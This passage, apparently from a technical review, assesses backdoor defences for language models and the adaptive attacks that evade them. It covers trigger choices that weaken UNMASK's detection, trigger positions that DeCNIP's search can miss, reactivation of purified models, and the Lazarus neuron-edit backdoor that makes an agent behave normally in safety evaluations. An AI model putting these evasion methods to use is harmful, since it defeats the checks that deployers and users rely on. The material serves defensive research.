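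Wang and colleagues also retrained backdoors with triggers meant to make the score less reliable. UNMASK caught every input with the common words "please", "given" and "function", at a false-alarm rate of 5%. It did less well with some phrases. For "beautiful butterfly gone", it caught 61% of triggered inputs when the backdoor's aim was to insert content, and at least 93% for the other three aims.

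These experiments measured only detection. A backdoor triggered by a phrase may be harder to remove than to detect, because UNMASK passes only the highest-scoring token to the removal step. Training the model to ignore "butterfly" might not make it ignore the whole phrase.

### Other kinds of language model

The result for masked diffusion models may not hold for classifiers like BERT. A classifier produces a single output, which the attack has to change, so penalizing differences in that output would work against the attack. An attacker would have to hide the backdoor in the internal activations instead, and Wang and colleagues' experiment doesn't measure what the attacker would lose by doing so.

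Text generators such as Llama choose one token at a time, so their first prediction covers only the beginning of the answer. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack*, report that a backdoor in such models can have a high attack success rate and a divergence close to a clean model's, and that their backdoor survived all seven defences they tried. A small difference in the first prediction therefore doesn't show that a backdoor in these models is weak.

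### Evading the search for a surrogate

DeCNIP, Patronus and UNMASK have to find a trigger, or something that works like one, before they can repair the model. An attacker who makes this search fail may not need to defeat the criterion. Yan and colleagues showed that detectors which reconstruct triggers become unreliable when a model reacts only to the exact trigger.

Backdoored models differ in how exactly an input must match the trigger, even when nobody tries to control this. In a backdoored Llama-2-7B, the trigger "BadMagic" drew harmful answers to 70% of 50 questions, and the fragment "gic" still did so for 32%. In a Qwen2.5-7B model, the figures were 50% and 6%. DeCNIP nevertheless found surrogates that worked on Qwen2.5, so this degree of exactness doesn't defeat the search.

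The trigger's position is another possible weakness. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* treats the position as unimportant, and DeCNIP tries its strings only at the start of the prompt. But in Llama-2, one of the paper's triggers, "Discussing OpenAI", worked on 66% of questions when placed at the start of the prompt and 18% when placed at the end. In Qwen2.5, the rates were 38% and 18%. DeCNIP might therefore miss a backdoor that responds only to a trigger at the end.

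### Reactivating a purified model

Some attackers can still retrain or query a model after it has been purified. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* examined models that existing purification methods had brought to a low ASR. Further training on a very small number of poisoned examples quickly restored the backdoor. A second attack restored it using only specially prepared queries to the purified model.

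The first attack requires the attacker to poison the user's later training data, and the second requires only access to the model's inputs. Any model can learn a new backdoor from poisoned data, and some altered inputs will fool almost any classifier, so a successful attack alone does not prove that a purified model retains part of its backdoor. The relevant evidence is how much easier the attack is on that model than on one that never had a backdoor.

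The paper attributes the weakness to purification that moves the weights too little away from the backdoored model. It proposes extra training that moves them further, which made the backdoor harder to restore while keeping clean accuracy high. This explanation fits a result in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*: Fine-Pruning brought the attack success rate close to zero but left most of the update's energy in the hijacked directions. Removing those directions leaves less for an attacker to reactivate, although low remaining energy does not show whether the backdoor can still be reactivated.

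### Lazarus

In November 2026, Microsoft published research on Lazarus, a backdoor that needs no poisoned data or retraining. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* reports that changing fewer than ten dormant neurons made an AI agent carry out an attacker's command when a trigger appeared, such as a change of date. The agent behaved normally in standard safety evaluations. The underlying paper, *Lazare, veni foras* (2026), describes edits to individual neurons in the final MLP block that limit changes to the model's harmless behaviour.

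Microsoft has not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack. The attacker needs write access to the weights and could get it through a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system, so a company's internally developed models are exposed too.

Lazarus differs from the evasive attacks above because it uses the neurons that Fine-Pruning targets. A ranking by average activation on clean text should place them among the first to prune, and a gradient score on clean data should rate them as unimportant. But one MLP block in Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons, so ten neurons are 0.07% of the block, and many of the others may also be inactive because the clean text doesn't cover their subject. Liu and colleagues had to remove most of a layer before their much simpler backdoors weakened. Pruning a text generator that heavily would probably remove a good deal of its specialised ability.

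Having the original weights makes the defender's task far easier. If the model is supposed to be an exact copy of a known release, any difference reveals tampering, and the defender can restore the original. If someone has legitimately fine-tuned the model, the defender has to separate the malicious changes from the harmless ones. Microsoft advises looking for large changes to a few weight vectors, since ordinary fine-tuning changes weights broadly.

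Without the original weights, the defender has to rely on anomalies. Microsoft found that advanced AI agents could spot unusual edits when asked to inspect the weights, but Microsoft researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos told Help Net Security that reliable detection requires comparing them with the unmodified weights. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) notes that the Lazarus detection tests included some false positives, and treats detection with and without reference weights as related but different problems.

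In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood, chief information security officer at the security company Exabeam, points out that Microsoft's announcement gives no detection rates, false-positive rates or costs for its AI auditors. He adds that catching experimental edits does not show that the scanner can reliably detect an attacker who designs around it. This is a good objection, and it also applies to the advice about concentrated changes, because an attacker who knows that defenders look for large edits to a few neurons has a reason to make smaller edits to many.

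### Which methods have faced an adaptive attacker

The table lists the adaptive tests of sanitisation methods described above. It lists UNMASK's detection and removal separately because a successful test of one does not cover the other.

| Method | The attacker's aim | Who tested it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning alone | Use neurons that clean inputs also activate | Liu and colleagues, who designed the method | The backdoor survived |
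| Fine-Pruning | The same | Liu and colleagues | The backdoor weakened or disappeared, with an ASR of 0% in some tests |
| UNMASK, detection | Reduce the trigger's effect on the first predictions | Wang and colleagues, who designed the method | ASR fell from 82% to 6% before any defence |
| UNMASK, detection | Use a phrase or a common word as the trigger | Wang and colleagues | 61% to 100% of triggered inputs detected |
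| UNMASK, removal | – | – | The adaptive experiments measured detection only |
| Existing purification methods | Restore the backdoor after purification | *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* | The backdoor returned after brief retraining or through queries |

The people who designed the defence also created every attack in the table except the reactivation attacks. They know the method's weak points best, but they have less reason than a real attacker to keep trying after the first attempt fails.

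The ASR figures given earlier for PURE, Fine-mixing, Fine-purifying, RECIPE, Patronus, CROW, BD-VAX, SafeSeek, DeCNIP, OrthoPurify, NEEDLE and the attention-head method of Jin and colleagues come from attacks that weren't designed to evade them. Each method depends on an assumption that an attacker can read about. BD-VAX, for example, assumes that the attacker's backdoor uses the same channels as the backdoors the defender plants. An attacker who knows this has a reason to use different channels, and the published results don't show whether BD-VAX would still work.
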